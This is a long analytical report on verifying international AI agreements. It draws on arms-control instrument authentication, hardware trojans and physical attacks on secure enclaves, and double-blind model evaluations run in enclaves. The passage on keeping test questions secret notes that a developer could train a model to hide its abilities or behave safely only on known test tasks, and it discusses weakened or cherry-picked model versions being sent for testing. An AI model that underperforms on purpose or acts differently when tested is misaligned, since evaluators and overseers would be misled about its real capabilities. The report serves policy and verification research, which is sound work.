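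The recording could have been old or shown some other procedure. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues) lists the precautions against this. Each morning the observers handed over an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They telephoned requests like "smile and wave at the camera" and noted the time. After open-mode measurements, the Russians brought them printouts to compare with the screen in the recording. Like the random number in an attestation request, the baggage tag proved that the evidence was fresh. Software can now generate convincing video, so these checks would be weaker evidence today.

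The observers also chose which plutonium source came next at one point, and at another they asked for a calibration with the empty container instead of the one that held calibration sources. The calibration failed, as it should have. The table lists the items that the AVNG measured and the lamps that the thresholds require.

| Item | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | Over 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
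| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 (days 1 and 2) | Green | Green | Red |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 (day 1) | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 (days 2 and 3) | Green | Red | Red |
| Imitator: californium and europium, no plutonium (day 2) | Red | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

Kondratov and colleagues report that the lamps were correct every time. On the last day, the operators filled in a groove on one container so that the instrument would treat it as secret, then repeated in secure mode a measurement they had just made in open mode. They then opened a door during a secure session, pressed the emergency stop and cut the mains power, and each time the system shut down as designed. The tests did not include an item heavy enough to pass the weight test that would fail the ratio test.

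Thron and colleagues conclude that all this increased the American observers' confidence that the AVNG had made the measurements and that the results matched the items, though they add that authentication generally can't produce absolute confidence. Several of the paper's American and Russian authors had worked on the instrument, so the paper isn't an outside assessment. Luke calls joint measurements on plutonium standards a less than ideal means of authentication. He also thinks the project took much too long, with staff turnover adding to the delays.

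The two countries had already tried this with the roles reversed in August 2000, when the United States demonstrated its own instrument to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos, using plutonium samples and an American weapon component. White (2012) notes in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* that the Americans certified the instrument for their own site and documented it as if Russia would authenticate it. The Russian visitors chose a sample for remeasurement. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, they could walk up to the system and question the engineers when it was off.

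No treaty ever used either instrument. Mayhew points out that the IAEA would still have had to authenticate the AVNG for itself. As of 2020, only one radiation detector had served in a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, according to Polack, Brubaker and colleagues in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (2020). It was a simple neutron counter, which inspectors used under the New START treaty to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. That treaty expired in February 2026. The AVNG shows that two rivals can build an instrument and test it together, but nobody knows whether it would have held up in a real dispute about cheating.

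### Choosing copies at random

The Americans at Sarov could not take the AVNG apart after it had measured something secret. In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues proposed random selection to avoid this problem. Under this scheme, the inspecting state uses one copy of the instrument and takes at least one other home to examine.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take another home. The inspected state does best by rigging five. The chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home a clean one is then 5/10 × 5/9, or 28%, and half the time the copy taken home would expose the cheating. If the inspectors take four copies home, the state does best by rigging two, and its chance of success falls to 11%. Taking more copies home can't lower that chance below 10%, because the state can rig a single copy and hope that the inspectors choose that one for use.

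MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection changes the authentication problem more than it solves it. Inspectors gain time and privacy to examine a copy in their own laboratory, but they have to be sure that the copies start out identical and that neither changes after the choice. The second condition is difficult to ensure when one copy is in a foreign facility. The 2012 scheme assumes even easier conditions, because it leaves aside cases in which one side isn't committed to the agreement, and those are the cases that concern an inspecting state worried about a forged attestation report.

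### What carries over to chips

Joint design and testing with known items also apply to security chips. Two states could agree on a chip's circuits and firmware, as the AVNG teams agreed on a specification, and each could keep a reference copy. Inspectors could load a program whose measurement they had already computed and check that the chip reports it. They could then load a slightly altered program, which would serve the same purpose as the californium imitator, and check that the report changes. A hidden switch could still go undetected in these tests, as a dishonest program in the AVNG could have in tests with known plutonium.

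Chips are easier to sample than room-sized instruments because a vendor makes thousands of them and an inspector can carry dozens home. Let f be the share of chips that the vendor has rigged and d the chance that examining a rigged chip reveals the change. If inspectors examine k chips, the chance that they detect no rigged chips is (1 − f·d)^k. The table gives the number of chips they must examine for a 95% chance of detecting at least one rigged chip.

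| Share of chips rigged | Every examination finds the change | One examination in ten finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 59 |
| 10% | 29 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,995 |

The right-hand column assumes that each examination succeeds or fails independently. If the laboratory's methods can't detect a certain kind of change at all, they will miss it in every chip, and a larger sample won't help.

Sampling also can't show who holds the signing keys. The AVNG had no secret key. It displayed its result with a lamp, and observers knew the result came from the instrument because they were watching it. An attestation report can be read far from the chip that signed it, so its value depends on who holds the key, and even the most thorough examination of a chip can't show whether somebody at the factory kept a copy. Each chip also has its own key, so even if nobody copied the key in the chip that the inspectors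 took home, that is no evidence about the key in the chip they left behind.

One remedy is for the vendor to deliver chips without keys. The inspectors would then choose some at random, and those chips would generate their keys in front of both sides. The inspectors would record the public keys and accept no others. But they would be relying entirely on the chips' circuits to generate keys that nobody else can work out.

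### Hidden changes in silicon

Those circuits are hard to check. In 2013 Georg Becker, Christof Paar and two colleagues described an alteration that the layer-by-layer photographs proposed by Baker and colleagues could miss. A transistor's behaviour depends on small amounts of impurities in the silicon, called dopants. Becker's team changed the dopants in a few transistors and left the wiring unchanged, so the altered chip would look normal on every wiring layer.

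An altered version of a design modelled on Intel's random number generator produced numbers with as little as 32 bits of real unpredictability instead of 128, and still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests. If a chip made its signing key with such a generator, there would be only 2^32 possible keys, about 4.3 billion. A computer trying 50,000 keys a second would get through them all in a day. The vendor could then work out a chip's private key from its public key, even if inspectors had watched the chip generate it and the key had never left the package.

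Later work is more encouraging. In 2014 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal altered dopants if the examiners look at the layer where the wires meet the silicon. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues at Bochum tested a method for comparing chips with their design files. They planted 40 small discrepancies in the files for four chips with features between 90 and 28 nanometres. The method found 37 and raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit cells. A determined inspecting state could probably do better. But current AI accelerators have much finer features, and the Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, compared with 275,000 in an Intel 386, the kind of processor that some American arms-control instruments used. White records that the designers of a later American instrument replaced the 386-class computer in one part of it with a single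 8-bit microcontroller.

Inspectors can also compare an instrument's behaviour with an earlier recording. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) recorded how a gamma-ray detector responded to a random series of settings, then replayed the series to check for changes. This exposed two kinds of simulated tampering, one of them based on adding false counts only during the hour of the inspection. The method needs a first recording from an instrument known to be clean, which inspectors don't have when they receive a chip from the inspected state's vendor. They could compare two of the vendor's chips with each other, but both might have the same alteration. Vavrek and colleagues describe authentication as an open problem in arms control even for these instruments, which are much simpler than the chips.

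### Open chip designs

Publishing the design of the security chip narrows the gap. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019, is a design for a small chip that can act as a root of trust. Anyone can read its circuit descriptions and firmware, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton began making production chips based on it in 2025. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started in 2022, is a comparable block for building into larger processors.

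For a treaty, a published chip design could serve much the same purpose as the AVNG's joint specification. Both states could study it for years before any negotiation, and neither would have to ask the other's vendor to disclose anything. A Chinese company could manufacture the chip, and American engineers could compare their microscope images of it with the public files. The chip can also be small and made on an older process with larger features. In 2023, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang showed that inspectors could look at a working chip through its back with infrared light, which passes through silicon. The images are too coarse to show single transistors, but inspectors could use them to detect that someone had replaced a whole block, and they would be examining the chip in use instead of another from the same batch.

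Even when a chip's design is open, manufacturers usually keep its memory blocks and analogue circuits proprietary. In OpenTitan, the analogue circuits include the physical source of randomness, the part a vendor might most want to tamper with. The manufacturer also certifies each chip's identity, so the inspectors would still need to record keys as the chips generated them.

In a data centre, a security chip of this kind would attest to the firmware loaded on an accelerator. Inspectors would still have to trust the accelerator's own circuits to run only that firmware, and no vendor has published the design of a leading AI accelerator. For radiation detectors, Polack and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to put the untrusted processor late in a chain of simple modules where data flows one way, so that it can't control anything before it. Inspectors can't do the same with an accelerator,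 because it does nearly all of the computation that a treaty on AI would limit.

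## Testing the inspected state's model on the inspector's premises

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model that might help people make biological weapons, and an agreement requires a foreign government to test it before release. The company won't hand over the weights (the numbers that training produced), because anyone with a copy could run the model. The government won't hand over its test questions, because the company could train the model on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the same deadlock between AI companies and outside testers. This deadlock doesn't arise with open-weight models, which testers can download.

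The company could instead encrypt the model and send it to the inspecting government's premises, to run only inside an enclave that the government can't read. A chip from the inspected state's own vendor helps more here than in any other arrangement. The company relies on the attestation report and could lose the weights if the report is false. The inspecting government hosts the server and would gain from a false report, but it can't give orders to a Chinese vendor such as Hygon, and Hygon has no reason to help a foreign government steal a Chinese model. If the server had an Intel processor and stood in an American facility, the company would have to wonder whether Washington could get Intel to sign a false report.

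### From encrypted weights to a score

Trask and colleagues have run tests of this kind between organisations in a commercial cloud. For a Chinese model on foreign soil, the procedure could go like this:

1. The company ships a server with a Chinese processor to the host's site. Before the server leaves, the company records that processor's public key, so that it can reject a report signed by any other chip.
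2. The host writes the program that will put the questions to the model. The company supplies a mock model, which accepts the same inputs as the real one and returns made-up answers, so that the host can try out its program.
3. Both sides read and approve the software that will run in the enclave, and each builds it separately from the source code. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same program, both arrive at the same measurement.
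4. The host starts the server and the company sends it a random number. The server returns a signed report with that number, the measurement and a new public key that the enclave has just generated. The company checks the report.
5. The company encrypts the decryption key for the weights with the enclave's new public key and sends it. The host can pass this message on but can't read it. The encrypted weights can arrive weeks earlier on an ordinary disk.
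6. The two sides cut the link to the company. The host loads its questions, the model answers them inside the enclave, and the program releases only the result that both sides agreed on.
7. The host shuts the server down. The processor discards the key that encrypted the enclave's memory, so whatever remains there is unreadable. The two sides then destroy the disks and memory modules together.

In step 3, the company should check most carefully what information the program releases. Suppose the agreed result is the number of dangerous answers to 1,000 questions. A number between 0 and 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, while a trillion one-byte weights hold 8 trillion bits, so even a malicious program couldn't leak anything useful.

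The host would learn more from the full answers. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the model has a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, all the answers together can carry at most about 2 megabytes, or 1/470,000 of the size of the weights. The company therefore needn't fear losing the weights, but it might still refuse to release the answers because they could contain dangerous instructions or help the host train a competing model.

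The host can also restart the server and rerun the test to collect more answers. The enclave loses the decryption key on restart and has to request it again, so the company decides how many runs to allow.

Either side may want to hide part of its code. Trask and colleagues suggest letting hidden code call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This protects both sides' secrets, but it doesn't stop hidden code from computing a misleading answer.

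The accelerator is a bigger obstacle. It isn't clear that any Chinese AI accelerator on sale can attest, so the company couldn't be sure that weights copied to one were safe from the host. If the host were American and used Nvidia accelerators, a vendor from the host's own country would hold part of the root of trust.

The company could avoid both problems by running the test on the processor alone, but that would be slow. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. A server that reads 400 gigabytes a second from memory would generate 12.5 tokens a second, so 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 22 hours. That speed is tolerable for a list of questions but much too slow for tests in which the model works on its own for hours, such as hacking exercises.

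### What the trials have shown

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave evaluation with Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

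The evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a company with a secret design wouldn't accept.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two trials of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which real secrets were at stake. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents them as the first of their kind for a proprietary model of this class. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. These came from a reserve set that MLCommons, an industry consortium, had never shown to any model. In the other, Singapore's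 AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The AVERI trial ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and one H100. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

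Trask and colleagues give no scores, so the trials show that two organisations can run the procedure with real secrets on both sides, but not whether it gave a correct picture of the model. They acknowledge several gaps. Within the project, Google couldn't rewrite the model to use only open-source components, so the testers couldn't inspect all the code, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

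Scale is another gap. The type of H100 used in the AVERI trial has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 of them for its weights alone, probably spread over several servers. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many servers as the next step. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises a related worry, that trusted output from a single chip may not give auditors enough information about a model that runs on many.

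Singapore's institute, a government body, tested a foreign company's model, so its trial comes closest to a test between states. But Singapore and the United States are on good terms, and even allies aren't guaranteed access. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give the British institute a new model before release, although it gave similar American organisations access.

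In the Google trials, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so it had no reason to fear that the host would steal its weights. Such theft would be a Chinese company's main worry about a server in a foreign government's building.

### The host has the machine

Trask and colleagues write that the host and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. This is too optimistic when the host is a state, though a Chinese company with a Hygon processor would find it reassuring.

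According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), AMD's design assumes that the software running the server is hostile but that whoever houses the server will not attack the hardware. In a commercial cloud, the same company usually runs the software and houses the server, so customers distrust it in one role and trust it in the other. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers of newer enclaves gave up resistance to physical attack in return for speed. A cloud provider risks its business if customers learn that it has tampered with a server, but a government that wanted the weights of a rival's best model would have far more reason to try.

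In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on commercial enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), Battering RAM and WireTap worked on third-generation Xeon server processors, and TEE.fail extended the attacks to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. TEE.fail, developed by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also worked on AMD's SEV-SNP with its newest protections.

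According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost less than $1,000. The team recovered secret keys from fully updated machines, including attestation keys in some cases. They also showed that stolen attestation keys can defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, so an attacker could run AI work without enclave protection.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel replied that it still considers such attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Asad and colleagues describe how AMD responded to an earlier physical attack. Its firmware now runs a check at start-up and includes the result in the attestation report. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes isn't realistic.

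The Intel and AMD notices cover only those companies' products, and SecurityWeek names only Intel, AMD and Nvidia, so these attacks don't show how secure Chinese enclaves are. Hygon built on AMD's technology, so its enclaves may have similar weaknesses. Before shipping a server abroad, a Chinese company would want test results for the exact processor in it.

A host that had extracted the server's attestation key could forge a report as easily as a dishonest vendor could. The company would then send the decryption key, giving the host the weights. Recording the processor's public key in advance, as in step 1, forces the host to attack that particular server, but the server is in the host's own building. In the earlier worked example, a cheater facing an independent vendor obtained a valid report only 5% of the time. If the host is a capable state that has had the server to itself for a night,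 that figure might be closer to 95%, even with an honest vendor.

A single failure would also harm the company more than it would harm an inspecting state that watches a data centre for years. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that getting round limits on AI development would take many compromised chips, whereas stealing a powerful model might take only one. The company couldn't undo the theft and might never discover it.

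### Guards, seals and a neutral site

The company needs to make sure that the host is never alone with the server. This is practical because a test lasts days or weeks, unlike the monitoring of a data centre. The company therefore doesn't need a chip that can withstand a foreign government indefinitely.

The company's guards could travel with the server and stay beside it, with the host's guards also present, until both sides had destroyed the disks and memory. The company would release the decryption key only after its people at the site confirmed over a separate line that the seals were intact and this was the server they had brought. A report would then show what software had started, and the guards would vouch that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

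Aarne and Petrie suggest that one bloc could design a protective enclosure for the other bloc's AI chips. The designer then has a strong reason to make the enclosure hard to open, because its rival might try to open it. In a test abroad, the Chinese company would design the enclosure and the host would have custody of it. Aarne and Petrie also mention nested enclosures, each from a different bloc, and devices that disable themselves when somebody tampers with them. Such a device could erase the enclave's memory if the host's police removed the guards and took the server.

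None of this is ready to use. Aarne and Petrie think existing tamper protection may not be good enough for high-stakes agreements, and that tamper protection is harder to verify than software. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures and small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure as unsolved research problems.

The host will want to examine the server before the test, which gives it a chance to alter the hardware. Random selection from several identical servers would help, as it would have with the AVNG. The host would take the spares apart in its own laboratory, and the company's guards would never leave the server chosen for the test.

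A neutral site reduces the host's motive to steal the weights. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) recommends that a neutral third party house such machines because physical attacks have become so cheap. But a neutral government could want the weights for itself, or come under pressure from a larger one, and Crypto AG's customers also trusted a neutral country. The company would still need its guards. The main gain from a neutral site is that neither side's police would control the building.

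### Keeping the test questions secret

The host also needs to keep its test questions secret. Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions, and another that found such leaks inflate scores. A company that wanted to pass could also leak questions deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the questions could train a model to hide its abilities on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them.

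The host needn't trust the Chinese server to keep its questions secret, because the host controls the room. It can line the room with metal to block radio signals, including any from a transmitter hidden in a chip, and filter the power supply so that no data can leave through the mains cable. The server has to exchange messages with the company during attestation, but this finishes before the host loads any questions. After step 6, only the agreed result comes out. The chips are destroyed before they leave the room, in case they secretly stored the questions.

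The shielded room therefore protects the host's secrets, and the enclave and guards protect the company's. In arms control terms, both sides can certify the arrangement, but the host still has to authenticate the score.

### Whether to believe the score

One server has to support several claims, and a Chinese vendor's signature is worth a different amount for each.

| Claim | Who relies on it | Who gains if it is false | Does that party have power over a Chinese vendor? |
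|---|---|---|---|
| The host can't read the weights | The company | The host | No |
| The agreed program produced the score | The host | The company and its government | Very probably |
| The company's public service uses the tested model | The host | The company and its government | Very probably, and the test server's report doesn't cover this claim anyway |

In relying on the score, the host is in the same position as Washington relying on reports from a Chinese data centre. A rigged processor could, for instance, replace the real answers with a harmless model's. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the vendor can rebuild the lowest layers of firmware, so users have to trust the vendor for them, which the company can easily accept but the host can't.

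Imamura proposes checking secret source code with a public auditing program that runs inside an enclave, examines the code and signs the result. This would help with the company's hidden code only if the host trusted the chip that signed, and the company would probably let its code run only on a Chinese chip.

If the company agrees to release the answers, the host can grade them itself and no longer depends on the server to count the dangerous ones correctly. The company would then worry that the host might alter the answers to make the model look bad, so the enclave can put a hash of all the answers into a signed report for the company. If the two sides later disagree about the score, the host shows the answers to a referee, who checks them against the hash.

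Known-answer tests can catch errors and crude cheating. The host could run the same open-weight model on the Chinese server and on its own computer, then compare the answers. With random sampling switched off, the answers should agree closely, although rounding differences between processors can make some diverge. But a rigged processor could detect the test model and compute correctly until the company's model was loaded, just as a rigged program in the AVNG could have detected the test plutonium.

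The host can believe a result that makes the model look dangerous much more readily than one that makes it look safe. If the model correctly solves difficult problems that the host has just written, some model on that server must have the ability, and anyone who rigged the processor would have no reason to make the model look more dangerous. If the model doesn't solve them, it may lack the ability, the processor may have replaced its answers, or the company may have trained it to fail. A high refusal rate is just as easy to fake, and the company wants both of these results in a safety test.

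### Whether the public gets the model that passed

Even a genuine score describes only the weights the company sent. The company could send a weaker version, or change the model after the test. It could send many versions and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the top score. If each unsafe version had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that sent 27 would have a 75% chance of getting at least one through. Imamura notes that signed audits have the same weakness because a developer can show only the favourable ones. An agreement should therefore limit the number of submissions and require the host to record every result.

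If the company offers the model to the public, the host can compare the refusal rates of the public service and the model in the enclave. It would divide its questions at random into two sets and put one set to each. It couldn't use the same questions for both, because the company sees everything sent to its service, and the host would have to treat those questions as no longer secret.

The table shows how many questions each set needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, assuming the model in the enclave refuses 95% of harmful requests.

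| Refusal rate of the public service | Questions needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 140 |
| 90% | about 435 |
| 94% | about 8,200 |

A large difference takes few test questions to detect, but a small one would exhaust most test collections. Differences can also have innocent causes. A public service usually adds its own instructions and filters, and results also depend on how testers phrase or sample questions. UK AISI reports from joint exercises with other countries' institutes that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The two sides would have to agree on the test settings, and the company would have to explain what its service adds to the model.

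The comparison can also reveal hidden abilities. The host could ask both versions hard but harmless questions from a neighbouring field, such as university virology. If the public service did much better, the company had probably weakened the version it sent. The host should ask through ordinary customer accounts in several countries, since a company that recognised the testers could direct their questions to the version that had passed.

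*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a technical way to link the tested model to the deployed one. The developer and the auditor run the test in an enclave and publish the signed result in a public registry. Users can then check that the service they reach runs the same model. This could work well for a company's own customers, but a foreign government would be relying on reports from Chinese processors in a Chinese data centre, and the chip vendor could sign such reports for any model.

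Some of the most worrying models may never be offered to the public. If a company uses a model only in its own laboratories, or supplies it only to its own government, the host has no public service to use for comparison.

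## Keeping a foreign model or secret test questions in the inspected state's data centre

A Chinese company might refuse to let its model leave the country, even with its own guards beside the server. Foreign inspectors would then have to run their secret test questions in China. An American model could also run in a Chinese data centre for commercial reasons, for instance if a Shanghai hospital wanted to use it without sending patients' records abroad. If the machine has a Hygon processor, the American owner of the questions or the model depends on an attestation report that traces back to Hygon's root key.

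The Chinese government might gain from a false report, since it could obtain a leading American model or see the questions that Chinese models will face. It can also very probably give Hygon orders. A Chinese processor suited the Chinese company that sent its model abroad because the foreign host had no power over Hygon, but that advantage disappears when China is the host.

### How a false report would give away the weights

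The American owner would release a model's weights as in a test abroad, by sending its decryption key once a signed report had passed its checks. If Hygon had forged the report, the key would go to a machine with no enclave. Anyone in China with a copy of the encrypted weights could then read them without touching the server's hardware.

Stealing the model or test questions is easier than cheating on a training limit, because a thief needs only one false report and can finish within minutes. Recording the processor's public key in advance wouldn't help the owner if Hygon had kept a copy of the private key.

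Test questions are easier to steal than weights because they are much smaller. Suppose the attestation report is genuine, but the processor has a hidden channel that leaks one megabit per second. Leaking a trillion one-byte weights would take 93 days, while leaking a thousand 600-character questions would take five seconds.

Leaked test questions would also do much less harm than leaked weights, because inspectors can write new questions, whereas a developer can't recall its weights. Inspectors could even check for a leak by writing one pool of questions, splitting it at random, using half this year and keeping the other half at home until next year's test, which would use both. Suppose next year's model refuses 95% of the reused harmful requests and 80% of the fresh ones. With about 75 questions in each half, the inspectors would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5%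 significance level. They would detect nothing if the host read the fresh questions as they arrived and replaced the answers to both halves.

### Whom the enclave still keeps out

The Chinese government isn't the only party that might want an American secret, and a Hygon enclave is useful against most of the others.

| Who wants the secret | What they would have to do | Does a Hygon enclave help? |
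|---|---|---|
| The data centre's staff | Read the memory of a machine they run | Yes, unless they attack the hardware |
| Other customers on the same server | Get out of their own virtual machine and into the owner's | Yes |
| Criminals who break in over the network | Take over the server's software, then read encrypted memory | Yes |
| A third country's spies | Subvert Hygon, or reach a guarded building in China | Yes, in most cases |
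| A Chinese competitor | The same as staff or criminals, or ask the government for help | Only if the government refuses |
| The Chinese government | Give Hygon an order | No |

Much of this protection depends on whether the Chinese government wants the secret kept. The physical attacks on American enclaves were cheap, so a technician with access to the server room might manage something similar on a Hygon machine. The government could protect the secret by posting guards, prosecuting thieves, and punishing Hygon for signing anything false, or it could use the same powers against the owner to take the secret for itself.

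A Hygon report is therefore useful if the owner already has good reason to think that Beijing will protect the secret, but the report doesn't provide that reason. Baker and colleagues consider only verification methods that could protect models, data and code from theft, even when a state is determined to cheat. A Hygon enclave in China wouldn't meet that standard for American secrets.

### Whether holding each other's models would keep both sides honest

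Reciprocity might give Beijing a reason not to steal an American model held in a Chinese data centre. If an American data centre also held a Chinese model, each government could punish theft by copying the model it held. Aarne and Petrie, who write about security hardware on AI chips more generally, assume that states can deter any attack they can detect by threatening retaliation.

Let V be the value of the stolen model to the thief and q the chance that the owner discovers the theft. Let B be what the thief would have gained if the arrangement had continued, and L what retaliation would cost it. A government that cared only about these quantities would steal when

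V > q·(B + L).

As an illustration, if B and L totalled $10 billion and the owner discovered theft 90% of the time, the model would have to be worth more than $9 billion to tempt the host. If the owner discovered it only 10% of the time, a model worth more than $1 billion would be enough.

The owner of stolen weights probably has a low chance of discovering the theft, because it still has its model and a forged attestation report looks like a genuine one. An owner could train the copy it sends to give an unusual answer to an unusual prompt, then try that prompt on Chinese services. This might catch a company that put the stolen model on sale, but not a military laboratory that kept it private. Otherwise, the owner would have to rely on spies and whistleblowers.

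The threat of retaliation is weak as well. The United States can threaten to copy the Chinese model only if it hasn't done so already, and China can't be sure of that. If Chinese officials suspect that their model has already been copied, they have less to lose by copying the American one, and American officials can reason in the same way. Better protection only partly solves this, because running the Chinese model on a Chinese server with Chinese guards would make it harder for the Americans to steal but also harder for them to retaliate.

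Reciprocity also works badly when one model is much better than the other, because the side hosting the better one has more to gain by stealing it. The two sides could exchange only models that were roughly equal, or old enough that a copy was worth little. But they might most want assurance about each other's newest models, and a model that greatly sped up weapons design or AI research could be worth more to a rival than the exchange itself. The incentive to steal would also grow in a crisis, when both governments expected the arrangement to end anyway.

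The embassies that the United States and the Soviet Union built in each other's capitals are a discouraging precedent. Soviet contractors made concrete parts for the new American building in Moscow without American supervision, and in 1985 the Americans stopped work after finding listening devices in the structure. The United States retaliated by keeping the Soviets out of their new offices in Washington for years. The New York Times reported in 2001 that the FBI had meanwhile dug a tunnel under the Soviet building to eavesdrop. The United States eventually replaced the top floors of its Moscow building, using American workers and materials.

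Reciprocity works better for test questions than for models. A set of questions is worth much less to a thief than a leading model is, and inspectors have some chance of discovering a leak by comparing a model's scores on old and fresh questions. If each government had to send its questions to the other's data centres every year, both would have a modest but continuing reason to keep the other's questions secret.

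### Gemini on customers' own machines

The Americans in Moscow ended up relying on their own builders, and a model's owner can similarly insist on a machine whose root of trust belongs to a vendor it trusts. Google already sells this kind of arrangement. Its Google Distributed Cloud runs in the customer's own building and can serve Google's Gemini models there. Nvidia describes the customers as public bodies, hospitals and financial firms whose rules had kept them from using Gemini in the cloud.

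Google says the system uses Intel's TDX to protect the processors and Nvidia's confidential computing to protect the accelerators. Dell, which makes the servers, says the model and the customer's data stay encrypted from the system's memory to the accelerator's memory. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* reports that customers' prompts are shielded from view and that the model's owner can guard the model against tampering and unauthorised access. These are largely the sellers' own claims.

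Google relies on attestation reports from Intel and Nvidia when it places Gemini's weights in a customer's building. A hospital or bank might gain from copying the model, but it has no power over either chip company, so the reports are useful to Google. If the customer attacks the hardware instead, Google can sue.

Neither point is as reassuring when the customer is a rival state. China couldn't order Intel to sign a false report, but it could give its own engineers unlimited time with the server, and Google couldn't expect a Chinese court to help. An American developer would want its own guards beside the machine, as the Chinese company did when it sent its model abroad.

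Customers also have reason to worry about the American government, which has some power over Google, Intel and Nvidia. They can reduce this worry by disconnecting the machine from the internet, as Google's product allows. A Chinese host could do this too, but Chinese officials have shown in another dispute that they have little trust in American AI chips.

### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed sales to resume. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

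According to the English version in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator's notice cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The notice didn't identify any back door found in an H20.

In May 2025, eight members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to build location verification into their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips and is one of the sponsors, had told Reuters that he also wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence.

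After its first denial, Nvidia published a longer answer in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It wrote that its accelerators "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and urged American policymakers to drop the idea of building such controls into chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* quotes Nvidia as calling this a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

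For a Chinese regulator, this denial has the same weakness as an attestation report from Nvidia, because the US government may be able to command the company.

### How a chip can prove where it is

A server in a known place can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that supports the bill, notes that developers have demonstrated this on Nvidia H100s. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds is therefore within 1,000 kilometres of it and can't be in China, since even the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

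A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is in China, because networks also cause delays. A fast reply shows that the chip is near the server only if the key is in that chip and nowhere else. The check therefore depends on the vendor's root of trust, as any attestation report does. The reply doesn't have to contain anything about what the chip is computing, so the check differs from a back door for reading a customer's data. Even so, a chip that regularly sends signed messages to American servers would do little to reassure the Chinese regulator.

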